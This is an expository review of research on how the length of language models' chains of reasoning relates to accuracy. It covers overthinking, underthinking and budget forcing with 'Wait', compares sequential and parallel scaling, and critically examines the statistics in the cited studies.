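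Suppose a model answers one question many times. In 70% of runs it is on track, writes 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. In the other 30% it is off track, writes 8,000 tokens and is right 20% of the time. The long runs are 70 percentage points less accurate than the short ones, even though length itself has no effect on accuracy in this example.

Applying the method of Hassid and colleagues to this model gives a pattern similar to theirs. A random run is right 69% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). Among 20 runs, the shortest is almost certainly on track, so it is right about 90% of the time, 21 percentage points above a random run. The longest is almost certainly lost, so it is right about 20% of the time, 49 points below a random run.

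The extra tokens could even be helping. If the lost runs had to answer after 2,000 tokens, perhaps only 5% of them would be right, so the additional 6,000 tokens would have quadrupled their accuracy to 20%. Long runs would still be 70 points less accurate than short ones. A low effort setting that stopped every run at 2,000 tokens would then score 64.5% on this question, and a higher setting that let the lost runs continue would score 69%. Raising the effort again would add nothing if the lost runs had already written as much as was useful. The model's scores would therefore rise with effort and then flatten, while its short attempts would still be more accurate than its long ones.

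The example shows only that the results could arise without length doing any harm. Length could also cause errors, for instance if the model reaches the right answer, keeps checking and switches to a wrong one. Lee and colleagues call this answer drift and detect it by finding places where the model commits to an answer before the chain ends. Answer drift does happen, but a correlation between length and error cannot show how many wrong answers come from it and how many come from runs that were never heading toward the right answer. The same uncertainty affects the "natural" arm of the inverse-scaling experiments, in which models determine their own reasoning length.

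### What failing chains look like

If getting lost is a large part of the explanation, long wrong chains should contain signs of it that long right chains lack. Lee and colleagues defined six signals that a program can detect from the text:

- repetition, when stretches of the chain overlap heavily in wording;
- hedging, with phrases such as "wait, no";
- abandonment, when the model announces that it will try another approach;
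- contradiction, with phrases such as "can't be right";
- recomputation, when the model derives the same number three or more times;
- unusual length compared with other attempts at the same problem.

Abandonment was the strongest single predictor of failure, and was 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in incorrect chains as in correct ones across all the models tested. Among Nemotron-4B chains of similar length, the incorrect ones recomputed numbers more often per 100 words in every length group and contradicted themselves somewhat more often. So a chain's content helps predict failure beyond what its length predicts. Problem difficulty may still contribute, because a model is likely to recompute more on hard problems.

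Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively" as signs of backtracking. On maths, R1-32B's correct chains contained 95 of these words on average and its incorrect chains 352. For QwQ-32B, the averages were 182 and 269. In almost all cases, incorrect chains also contained more of these words than correct chains of similar length. R1-670B on maths was an exception. The counts are a crude measure of backtracking, since they include "but" and a model can write "wait" without backtracking.

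The extreme case of a lost run is a loop, in which the model repeats the same text until it reaches the token limit. Huang and colleagues classed a reply as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. By this strict test, 2,848 of the 3,298 replies that hit the limit in their programming experiments (86%) were loops. Looping replies are among the longest possible and are usually wrong, but they are wrong because the model got stuck rather than because of their length, so cutting them off sooner would save tokens without making them correct. Two ordinary settings make loops more likely: always picking the most probable token and adding very little randomness to the choice.

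Loops may also explain some very high counts in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. Prompted with only the question, R1-32B wrote an average of 414 reflections ("Wait, ..." and the like) per AIME 2024 problem and solved 10% of the problems. With worked examples in the prompt, it wrote 2.6 reflections and solved 43%. The paper attributes the excess to overfitting, meaning that the model learned the habit of reflecting too strongly in training. Yet Hassid and colleagues got 71.8% from the same model on the same exam without such examples, though they counted only chains that finished. The gap suggests that the 10% came from replies that had broken down, perhaps because of how the experimenters ran the model. If so, the examples may have helped by preventing the breakdown, and the result is a poor guide to how much a working model should reflect.

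### Underthinking

A chain of reasoning can also be long because the model keeps dropping good ideas, which *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls underthinking. The study tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on hard problems and used another model to split each reply into "thoughts", with a new thought beginning whenever the model changed its approach. On AIME 2024, wrong answers were more than three times as long as right ones (225% more tokens) and switched thoughts about five times as often. Two non-reasoning models, one from Qwen and one from Meta, wrote about the same amount whether they were right or wrong. The link between length and error therefore seems to arise because reasoning models keep going when they have trouble with a problem.

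Wang and colleagues thought the model might be switching because it found a workable approach but didn't stick with it, or because it didn't understand the problem and tried one useless approach after another. To find out which, they gave two other reasoning models the correct solution to each problem and asked whether each thought in the wrong answers could lead to it. They counted a thought as correct if either model gave it the top confidence score. Over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought.

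In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview worked on a problem with two equations that describe ellipses. In its first thought, which took 411 tokens, the model recognised the ellipses and set the two expressions equal, which is a sound way to begin. It then wrote 7,270 more tokens in 24 further thoughts and finished with a guess.

The underthinking score measures this waste. For each wrong answer, it is the share of tokens that come after the first correct thought, and the score for a test is the average over all wrong answers. In the ellipse example, the first correct thought ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the score is about 95%. An answer with no correct thought scores zero, since the model presumably never understood the problem. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 65% on the hardest MATH-500 problems, 59% on GPQA-Diamond and 37% on AIME 2024.

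These figures depend heavily on judges that were not very accurate. Wang and colleagues tested them on the final thoughts of 90 replies, where the answer showed whether the thought was right. The judges accepted 83% of the right thoughts, but also 18% of the wrong ones. If such mistakes were independent, the judges would have a 70% chance (1 − 0.818⁶) of accepting at least one thought in a reply made up of six wrong ones. Many wrong answers probably have more than six thoughts, which would raise that chance, but the judges' mistakes about one problem are probably related, which would lower it. Judging errors could still account for much of the reported 70% result. Showing the judges the correct answer may also have made them more lenient.

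Better evidence comes from changing the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues made QwQ-32B-Preview less likely to produce words that start a new thought, without retraining it, and they report higher accuracy on all three tests. This suggests that some switching between thoughts causes errors. The remedy is to follow each line of reasoning for longer, so a model can write too many tokens in total but too few on each idea.

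Su and colleagues use "underthinking" differently, to mean chains that are too short for a hard question. Each of their two models wrote about 12% fewer tokens on MATH problems that both models failed in all ten attempts than on problems that only the DeepSeek model always failed. They think the models either did not recognise how hard these problems were or lacked the knowledge to get further. For this kind of error, a low token count is a symptom of not knowing what to do, so asking for more tokens might not help.

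### Training models to write shorter chains

If long chains caused errors, training a model to write shorter ones should raise its accuracy. To test this, Hassid and colleagues had QwQ-32B answer 1,000 questions ten times each, then fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the shortest answers, the longest answers or a random selection. The copy trained on the shortest answers averaged 57.9% on the three maths competitions, compared with 56.3% for random answers and 56.0% for the longest. However, its chains were only 6% shorter than those of the copy trained on random answers. The shortest answers were probably also correct more often, which would make them better training material regardless of length.

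Su and colleagues trained their small models to prefer shorter answers, regardless of whether the answers were right. Correct answers became 10% to 25% shorter and wrong ones shrank by more, while accuracy stayed fairly high. At least a tenth of the text in correct answers was therefore unnecessary. This is evidence that the models' reasoning was too long, but not that the extra length made them less accurate, because shortening it would then have raised accuracy.

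Lee and colleagues tested brevity more directly by training Nemotron-4B with reinforcement learning. They gave one version a bonus for short, correct chains of reasoning and rewarded another only for correct answers. Across four maths benchmarks, the model averaged 56.9% with the bonus and 57.0% without it. On AIME 2024, where they averaged 32 attempts per problem, the bonus lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 58.5%. Models trained with the bonus were less able to recover from a wrong intermediate answer, which longer chains allow.

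They also tried rewarding each stretch of a chain according to whether it ended in a right or wrong intermediate answer. The model gets credit for finding the right answer even if it later abandons it, and a penalty for the text that led it away. Average accuracy rose to 57.5%, half a point above ordinary training. It reached 59.5% when the method was combined with a variant of reinforcement learning that scored 58.1% by itself. Teaching the model which parts of its reasoning had been useful thus produced small gains, whereas rewarding brevity alone produced none on average.

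## Forcing a model to keep thinking

When a model decides for itself how long to reason, it may reason longer because it is already struggling, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length on accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by waiting until the model is about to stop, making it continue, and comparing its answers before and after the extra reasoning. The best-known experiment, in early 2025, found that the extra reasoning raised accuracy. In later experiments that made models continue for much longer, accuracy fell.

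### Budget forcing

A reasoning model produces a special end marker when it has finished reasoning, and then it gives its answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used this marker to control the length of the reasoning, a method they called budget forcing. To lengthen a chain, they did the following:

1. The model reasons as usual until it is about to produce the end marker.
2. The program that runs the model blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait" to the chain instead.
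3. The model continues from "Wait" as if it had written the word itself.
4. The program repeats this a set number of times, or until the chain reaches a set length, and then lets the model answer.

To shorten a chain, the program inserts the end marker early, so the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.

In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", finds two and tries to stop. After the word "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

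The model in these experiments, s1-32B, was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Budget forcing raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The best result used an average of 7,320 reasoning tokens per problem. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 56.6% to 59.6%, and accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end marker two, four and six times. Accuracy had levelled off by six, and they warn that blocking the marker too often can send the model into a loop.

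The main chart in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* shows accuracy rising steadily with reasoning length, but much of that rise comes from chains of reasoning that were cut short. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested shortening and lengthening separately. Every model in the shortening test lost accuracy as the limit fell, including ordinary models with no training on long reasoning. This part of the curve shows only that a model does worse when it has to answer before it finishes reasoning.

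Adding "Wait" to make a model keep thinking had small and erratic effects. The score of s1 rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. R1-32B scored 77.8% on AIME 2024 with zero, one or two additions of "Wait". It kept the same answer 98.9% of the time after the first, and 55.6% of its replies after the second repeated the previous reply word for word. Each repeated token still required a forward pass but did not improve accuracy here.

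### Forty rounds of revision

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, doubted that open models built to reproduce the abilities of OpenAI's o1 improve with longer reasoning. They took finished solutions to 90 AIME problems, removed the final answer and added either "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model gave a higher probability of coming next. They repeated this 40 times.

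When forced to keep thinking, QwQ-32B-Preview and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became steadily less accurate. The distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved at first and then fluctuated, as did LIMO, a model fine-tuned on a small set of long solutions. These gains stopped after about ten rounds of continued thinking and came mainly from solutions that were initially short, perhaps because the models had stopped too early on those.

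The models rarely corrected their mistakes, and the share of answers that went from wrong to right was always below 10%. R1-32B kept a wrong answer 72% of the time, so most of its extra reasoning had no effect on the score. QwQ-32B-Preview kept a wrong answer only 32% of the time, but it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones, so more revision lowered its accuracy.

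### A rise and a fall

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, forced models to produce much longer chains of reasoning. They tested three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the maths sets GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. One method added "Wait" a varying number of times. The other added "Wait" as often as needed to reach an exact length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens, and stopped the reasoning there.

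With the first method, accuracy rose and then fell for every model on every set. The 1.5-billion-parameter model normally wrote 385 reasoning tokens on a GSM8K question and scored 82.2%. At an average of 1,100 tokens it scored 87.3%, and at 15,980 it scored 70.3%. That 17-point drop amounts to more than 200 of the 1,320 questions, far too many to be due to chance. On MATH-500, the same model gained 1.5 points as its reasoning grew from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens. At 16,109 tokens its accuracy had fallen to 78.3%, about five points below its normal score.

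At 15,980 tokens, the model writes about 41 times as much as it normally would on a school-level word problem. One question asks how much profit Josh makes by buying a house for $80,000 and spending $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%. The model correctly answered $70,000 with its normal reasoning and again after 5,000 tokens, but after 12,000 tokens it answered that he lost $10,000.

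The second method can also stop the model in the middle of a step. When asked to simplify √242, the model gave the right answer, 11√2, with a budget of 256 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, it was factorising 242 again when the budget ran out just after "242 = 2 ×", and it gave 2 as its answer. The interruption caused this error at least as much as the extra reasoning did. At 16,000 tokens, the model scored about 25 points lower when stopped at an exact count than when "Wait" was added, so interruptions may have lowered accuracy in general.

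### The variance explanation

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simple probability model. Each answer is a point on a line, and the language model's answers follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance s², which measures how widely they spread. The reward for an answer is the height at that point of a second bell curve, centred on the right answer, with variance v. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d.

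The expected reward is the average height of the reward curve over all the answers the model might give. One way to calculate it is to treat the reward curve as the distribution of a random error added to the model's answer. The expected reward is then the probability density with which answer plus error lands exactly on the right answer. The sum of two independent Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of theirs. Writing S for s² + v, the expected reward is:

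1/√(2πS) × exp(−d²/2S)

As S grows, the first factor shrinks because a wider curve has a lower peak, while the second grows because the right answer is less far out in the tail. The derivative of the logarithm of the expected reward with respect to S is −1/(2S) + d²/(2S²), which is zero when S = d². The expected reward is therefore highest when the two variances add up to the squared gap.

Suppose the gap d is 3 and the reward variance v is 1. The expected reward peaks at about 0.081, when the answer variance is 8. It is about 0.030 at an answer variance of 1 and about 0.038 at 100. If the gap is smaller than the width of the reward curve (d² < v), any increase in answer variance lowers the expected reward.

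Ghosal and colleagues propose that each "Wait" makes the model's answers more random. They attribute the early gains in accuracy to the model's more varied answers matching the right one more often by chance, rather than to better reasoning. As evidence, they measured entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers vary more. On GSM8K, the entropy of the smallest model's answers rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy was improving, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell.

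The one-dimensional model describes maths problems poorly because their answers are either right or wrong. If the right answer is 70,000, then 69,999 and −10,000 both score zero, so a wider spread of answers doesn't help by bringing some of them closer. Greater randomness can still help when the right answer is the model's second choice, but blind guesses are hardly ever right. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. The smallest model's early gain on GSM8K was about 67 questions, and most of these gains probably came from reasoning that led to the right answer.

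The entropy figures are also hard to interpret. At 16,109 tokens on MATH-500, the model was right 78.3% of the time, and correct answers to the same question match. For the average entropy to reach 3.0, the wrong answers would have to spread evenly over more than a thousand values per question. The measure probably also reflected differences in how the model worded its final reply.

A simpler model tracks only whether answers are right or wrong. Suppose each "Wait" turns a share a of right answers wrong and a share b of wrong answers right. A language model that starts at 82.2% has 4.6 times as many right answers as wrong ones, so its accuracy rises only if b is more than 4.6 times a. After many rounds, accuracy settles at b/(a + b) wherever it started. With a at 2% and b at 5%, it settles at about 71%. Fixed rates cannot produce a rise followed by a fall, but changing rates can. The first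 "Wait" might lead the model to fix most of its careless mistakes, and later ones would then have few left to fix but could still turn right answers wrong.

### Returns at each budget

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) measured the gain from each extra block of reasoning. The study used budget forcing on R1-32B and s1-32B, with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

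| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 |
| 6,000 | 50.2 | 44.5 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 |

R1-32B gained 3.2 points for every 500 tokens up to 2,000, but 0.9 points between 4,000 and 8,000, and about 0.25 between 8,000 and 12,000. Most of this curve shows the effect of cutting chains short, as Wu found with s1. In tests by Hassid and colleagues, R1-32B averaged about 11,200 tokens on similar competition problems when it could stop by itself. Its accuracy therefore stopped rising at roughly the length at which it would have stopped by itself.

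Any harm from forced reasoning would show in the decline after 12,000 tokens, which is very small. R1-32B lost 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to −0.4 points and conclude that the loss is real, but 60 problems are too few to support so narrow an interval. They also ran the models without randomness, so each score should match a whole number of correct answers, but 54.9% of 60 is 32.94. On GPQA-Diamond, R1-32B fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

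Zhou and colleagues also tracked each problem as the budget grew, counting positive flips (a wrong answer becomes right) and negative flips (a right answer becomes wrong). Negative flips outnumbered positive ones from about 7,000 tokens. However, the counts from 12,000 tokens onwards are 24 positive flips and 79 negative ones, a net loss of 55 right answers, while the accuracy table shows a loss of half a problem. Because of this mismatch, the counts are weak evidence for where extra reasoning becomes harmful.

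Their results on problem difficulty are more plausible. On MATH-500, where problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. A single budget for the whole test would therefore be too long for some problems and too short for others, and lower accuracy on the easy ones could cancel out gains on the hard ones.

To check that budget forcing had not caused the decline, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 chains in which R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens without forcing. Accuracy fell with length at almost the same rate in these chains as in forced ones. But as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the unforced chains came mostly from harder problems, so the comparison again confounds length with difficulty, which forcing was meant to prevent.

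### "Wait" is itself content

Besides lengthening the reasoning, budget forcing inserts an expression of doubt, "Wait", just as the model has settled on an answer. In ordinary writing, "Wait" usually comes before a correction, so a model that continues from it is likely to look for a mistake even if there is none. Accuracy might then fall because the model questioned a right answer rather than because it processed more tokens.

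Zhou and colleagues read 80 negative flips, in which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one. They classed 54 as cases where the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one, the model correctly counted 220 arrangements, began again with "Wait, I should double-check", decided that it had counted some twice and changed its answer to 198. In another 16 cases, the model tried a second valid method but made an error carrying it out. The last ten were degraded text, such as equations repeated without progress.

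Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether the choice of word affects the result by blocking the end marker twice and adding different words, or none. If the word matters, the effect of forcing cannot be due to length alone. The table gives the accuracy of s1-32B in per cent.

| Extension | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Marker blocked, no word added | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
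| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The model did worst when no word was added, solving about 14 fewer of the 500 MATH problems and nine fewer of the 198 GPQA questions than with "Wait". The differences between the three words are too small to mean much, since "Wait" led by only one problem on AIME. So a prompt to reconsider seems to have helped this model, at least for the first two extensions. That weakens the objection that "Wait" by itself causes the harm, although the word may do more harm at the twentieth repetition than at the second.

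The test also suggests that accuracy depends on the text, not only on the number of forward passes. Blocking the marker without adding a word still makes the model compute more, yet its scores fell on two of the three sets. The model then has to continue from a point where it would have stopped, which it seldom had to do in training. Muennighoff and colleagues don't report how many tokens each version produced, so length could still explain part of the difference.

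None of these experiments included a neutral continuation of the same length, such as an instruction to restate the solution, so the drop in accuracy under forcing could come from the extra length, the repeated doubt or the unfamiliar situation. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) notes from earlier work that reasoning models sometimes abandon correct answers without any forcing, so forcing cannot be the only cause of doubt.

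### One long chain or several short ones

Ghosal and colleagues also compared two ways of spending the same number of tokens. In one, they kept adding "Wait" to a single chain of reasoning until it reached about 16,000 tokens. In the other, the model wrote several chains of normal length that added up to the same total, and they took the most common answer. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the single long chain scored 11.8 points below the model's normal score and voting scored 10.1 points above it, a gap of about 22 points.

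If accuracy depended only on how many tokens a model generated, the two versions would have scored about the same. Zeng and colleagues note that sequential scaling takes more computation per token, because each new token attends to all the tokens before it, so the long chain used more computation. The result is therefore evidence against the strongest form of the added-computation account, in which the amount of processing explains the whole benefit of reasoning.

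The comparison provides less evidence against weaker forms of the account. The account concerns processing that feeds into an answer, and in the parallel version only about 385 reasoning tokens feed into each answer. Voting then discards mistakes that appear in only a few chains, an effect that neither account describes. The experiment also compares chains of normal length with one that the model would never have written on its own, which has all the problems of repeated "Wait" prompts.

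Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME. Forcing R1-32B to revise its solutions raised accuracy up to about 10,000 tokens but gave no further benefit. Voting among 16 solutions raised its score to 72.9%, from 59.8% with two solutions, where a vote cannot help because the two either agree or tie. Giving extra weight to answers from shorter solutions raised the score to 73.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, going from two solutions to 16 added only two points with an ordinary vote.

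*ParaThinker* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason along several paths and then combine them. The model kept improving on AIME 2024 as its total token budget grew, while a single chain of reasoning gained nothing from a budget beyond 32,000 tokens.

Other studies favour sequential scaling. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared sequential and parallel scaling at equal token budgets, using five open models and three reasoning benchmarks. Sequential scaling did better in 95.6% of configurations, with gains of up to 46.7%. In this study, each chain explicitly builds on earlier attempts. This is closer to revising a draft than to blocking a model from stopping, which may explain why the results are so much better than those from "Wait".

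Voting also works poorly when the chains are too short. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 models on long tasks with many steps. One version wrote a chain of thought before each reply. Another replied without reasoning, but produced enough replies to use the same number of tokens and took a vote. The vote helped slightly but fell far short of the chain of thought, as one would expect if later steps need the results of earlier ones. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly found that a vote among up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model did not match s1-32B, although s1-32B had also had extra training.

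Voting works when a chain is already long enough to solve the problem most of the time. If each GSM8K chain had an independent 82.2% chance of being right on every question, a vote among three would score 91.6%, and a vote among 40 would score almost 100%. The actual vote, with a budget for about 40 chains, scored about 92%. On the remaining 8% of questions, the model's most common answer was presumably wrong, so more votes would not help. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same limit for problems that a model is unlikely to solve in one attempt. Parallel scaling often needs exponentially more compute to solve each additional problem, and the paper concludes that solving such problems depends on spending more compute on individual answers.

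## Cutting chains short to see when the right answer appeared

Researchers can also look for harmful overthinking in chains that models write without being forced to continue. They cut a finished chain after each step and make the model answer from each shortened version. If the model is right after ten steps but wrong at the end, the later steps seem to have caused the error.

This comparison is closer than one between separate long and short attempts at a question, because both answers share the same opening steps. However, cutting a chain removes both text and forward passes. The method can therefore show when further reasoning stops helping, but not whether reasoning helps through its content or through the added computation.

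### Verbose and harmful overthinking

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues applied this method to five models that reason about images as well as text. They used six sets of questions, mostly about diagrams and mathematical figures, and treated each line of a chain as a step. After each cut, they added the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the start of a final answer, which the model then completed. They also cut before the first step, so the model answered with no reasoning.

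They count everything after the first right answer as overthinking, which is verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if it is wrong. The harmful rate is the share of all questions where a right answer appears somewhere in the chain but the final answer is wrong.

They also calculate the score a model would get if it always stopped at its first right answer. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires the answer key. The gain in score equals the harmful rate, the share of chains that were right at some stage but ended wrong, because chains that end right score a point either way.

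On the image questions, ideal stopping raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. Caldarella and colleagues are inconsistent about the largest gain. Their abstract puts it at up to 21%, and their text reports 23.3 points for a model called R1-VL on the MathVision set. Their results for two text-only models include gains of about 33 points:

| Model and test | No reasoning (%) | Full chain (%) | Ideal stopping (%) | Steps in full chain | Steps with ideal stopping |
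|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 514.2 | 144.9 |

The AIME figures are based on few problems. They don't match whole numbers of right answers on a 30-problem exam (58.3% of 30 is 17.5), so they probably come from repeated runs or a different selection of problems.

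To find out why models lose right answers, Caldarella and colleagues used a judge model to compare the last cut that gave a right answer with the full chain in 4,842 harmful chains from the image questions. The judge sorted each error as visual, calculation or logical. Visual errors include misreading a picture, such as deciding that two bricks are missing from a wall. Calculation errors are mistakes in arithmetic or algebra. Logical errors include contradictions and unjustified changes of answer. Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any model on any question set. On MathVerse, a set of geometry and other maths problems with figures, logical errors made up more than half of the cases for four of the five models.

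The judge had no category for a right answer that the model had never worked out, and its instructions were to pick the best available category even when the case was ambiguous. A lucky guess that the model later dropped would fit the definition of a logical error, because nothing in the chain would justify the change.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model answers four-option questions by guessing at random, independently at each of ten cuts and again at the end. The chance that at least one of the ten guesses at the cuts is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, and the final guess will be wrong 75% of the time. By the definition above, this model would show harmful overthinking on about 71% of questions, and ideal stopping would raise its score from 25% to about 96%.

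A real model tends to repeat its answer at neighbouring cuts, because they contain nearly the same text. Qwen3's chains on GPQA, which has four options per question, averaged 125 steps. If the model had guessed independently at each cut, almost every chain would have included the right option, yet ideal stopping reached only 77.9% accuracy. Guessing therefore inflates the harmful rate by less than in the example, but the published figures don't show by how much.

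Caldarella and colleagues respond to this objection by comparing question formats. They argue that if lost answers were mostly random changes, multiple-choice questions should show more of them, because a guess among a few options is often right. Instead, the harmful rate was 0.11 on multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on free-form ones, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

This reply is not enough. The two groups contain different questions, and the free-form ones may be harder. Harder questions tend to produce longer chains, which have more cuts where the right answer could appear. They also tend to produce more wrong final answers, and a right answer can count as lost only if the final answer is wrong. A free-form answer can also be easy to hit by chance. In the brick example, the model moved from six to five, and a model unsure of a count will probably choose among a few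 neighbouring numbers. Even on AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, independent blind guesses at 372 cuts would include the right one about 31% of the time. Asking the same questions in both formats would be a fairer test. Researchers could also count how often chains pass through each wrong option, since passing through the right one means little if chains pass through wrong ones just as often.

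*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) gives more direct evidence that early forced answers are often not conclusions the model has reached. Mo, Zhao and Geng tested two reasoning models on three maths sets, asking for an answer at each cut in two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third, so an early forced answer depends heavily on the wording of the request.

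Caldarella and colleagues also tried a second wording, and the questions ranked in much the same order by how soon the right answer appeared. The two rankings could agree even if many of the right answers were lucky guesses, because a model will reach the right answer sooner on easy questions anyway.

Two other studies used methods that are less exposed to guessing. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the model changed its answer and changed back within a few sentences about three times per chain. They therefore counted a change only if it lasted for several sentences. The first-right-answer rule has no such filter, so it counts even a brief change to the right answer.

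*DyCon* (2026) reports a test that did not force the model to answer early. A judge model read each chain and marked the step where the right answer first appeared in the text. The median position was 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for a small Qwen3 model. At that point, the model may only have been considering the answer as one candidate.

### Sixteen answers at every cut

Asking for several answers at each cut can reduce the role of luck. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* with six open reasoning models, which wrote 16 chains for each of 963 questions. The researchers cut each chain about every 256 tokens, generated 16 answers from each cut, and took the share that were right as the accuracy at that point.

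They then found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy and calculated two measures from it. The overthinking ratio is the share of reasoning tokens that come after that cut. Accuracy degradation is the accuracy at that cut minus the accuracy at the end of the chain. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Test | Accuracy with no reasoning (%) | Accuracy with full chain (%) | Overthinking ratio (%) | Accuracy degradation (points) |
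|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1 | 67.2 | 57.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 69.1 | 94.6 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.0 | 63.2 | 61.4 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 12.4 |

Averaged over the four tests, 64.3% of the reasoning came after the best cut, and accuracy was 9.0 points lower at the end than at that cut. More reasoning after the best cut did not go with a larger loss of accuracy. MATH-500 had the highest overthinking ratio and the smallest loss, and the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.33 across the 24 pairs of model and test. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, falls became more common relative to rises.

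Both measures overstate the problem because of how they pick the reference point. The best cut can never score below the last one, so accuracy degradation cannot be negative even if further reasoning helps, and it can be large even if further reasoning has no effect. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right at each of 20 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best of the 20 measured accuracies will average about 73%, so the chain will appear to have lost 23 points. This error should be large on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options and moderate scores, and GPQA-Diamond shows the largest loss.

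Guan and colleagues tested how the number of answers per cut affects the expected degradation. It was 11.1 points with 4 answers, 9.9 with 8, 9.3 with 12 and 9.0 with 16. The estimate was still falling at 16, so the true degradation is probably below 9.0 points.

The overthinking ratio has a different flaw. If a model's accuracy is 0% at every cut, the earliest cut with the highest accuracy is the one before any reasoning. The whole chain then counts as overthinking, even though the reasoning never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

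Guan and colleagues also calculated how accurate the model would be if each chain stopped at the best possible point. The full chains scored 72.3% by this method. Choosing the best cut for each chain separately would raise that to about 81%, and this 9-point difference is the degradation already described. Choosing one token limit per question for all 16 chains would raise it to about 76%. The gain is smaller partly because chains for the same question can need different lengths, and partly because each choice is based on many more answers, so luck has less effect.

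### Continuing again from a right answer

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, worked mainly with the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on MATH-500. They checked the model's answer every 512 tokens. To avoid choosing the best point of a chain, they marked the first right answer within 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the chain ended. From each of the resulting 379 points, they had the model continue four times with fresh random choices.

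If further reasoning did no harm, all of these continuations would end in the right answer. On average 96.4% did, a loss of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. Some of the 379 answers may have been lucky guesses that sound reasoning then replaced, which would inflate the measured loss here too. Even so, it is far below the loss that *Thinking Past the Answer* reports.

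The losses came from a few problems on which the model repeatedly switched from the right answer to a wrong one. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended wrong, the new continuations kept the right answer only 48% of the time, compared with 98% at the other points.

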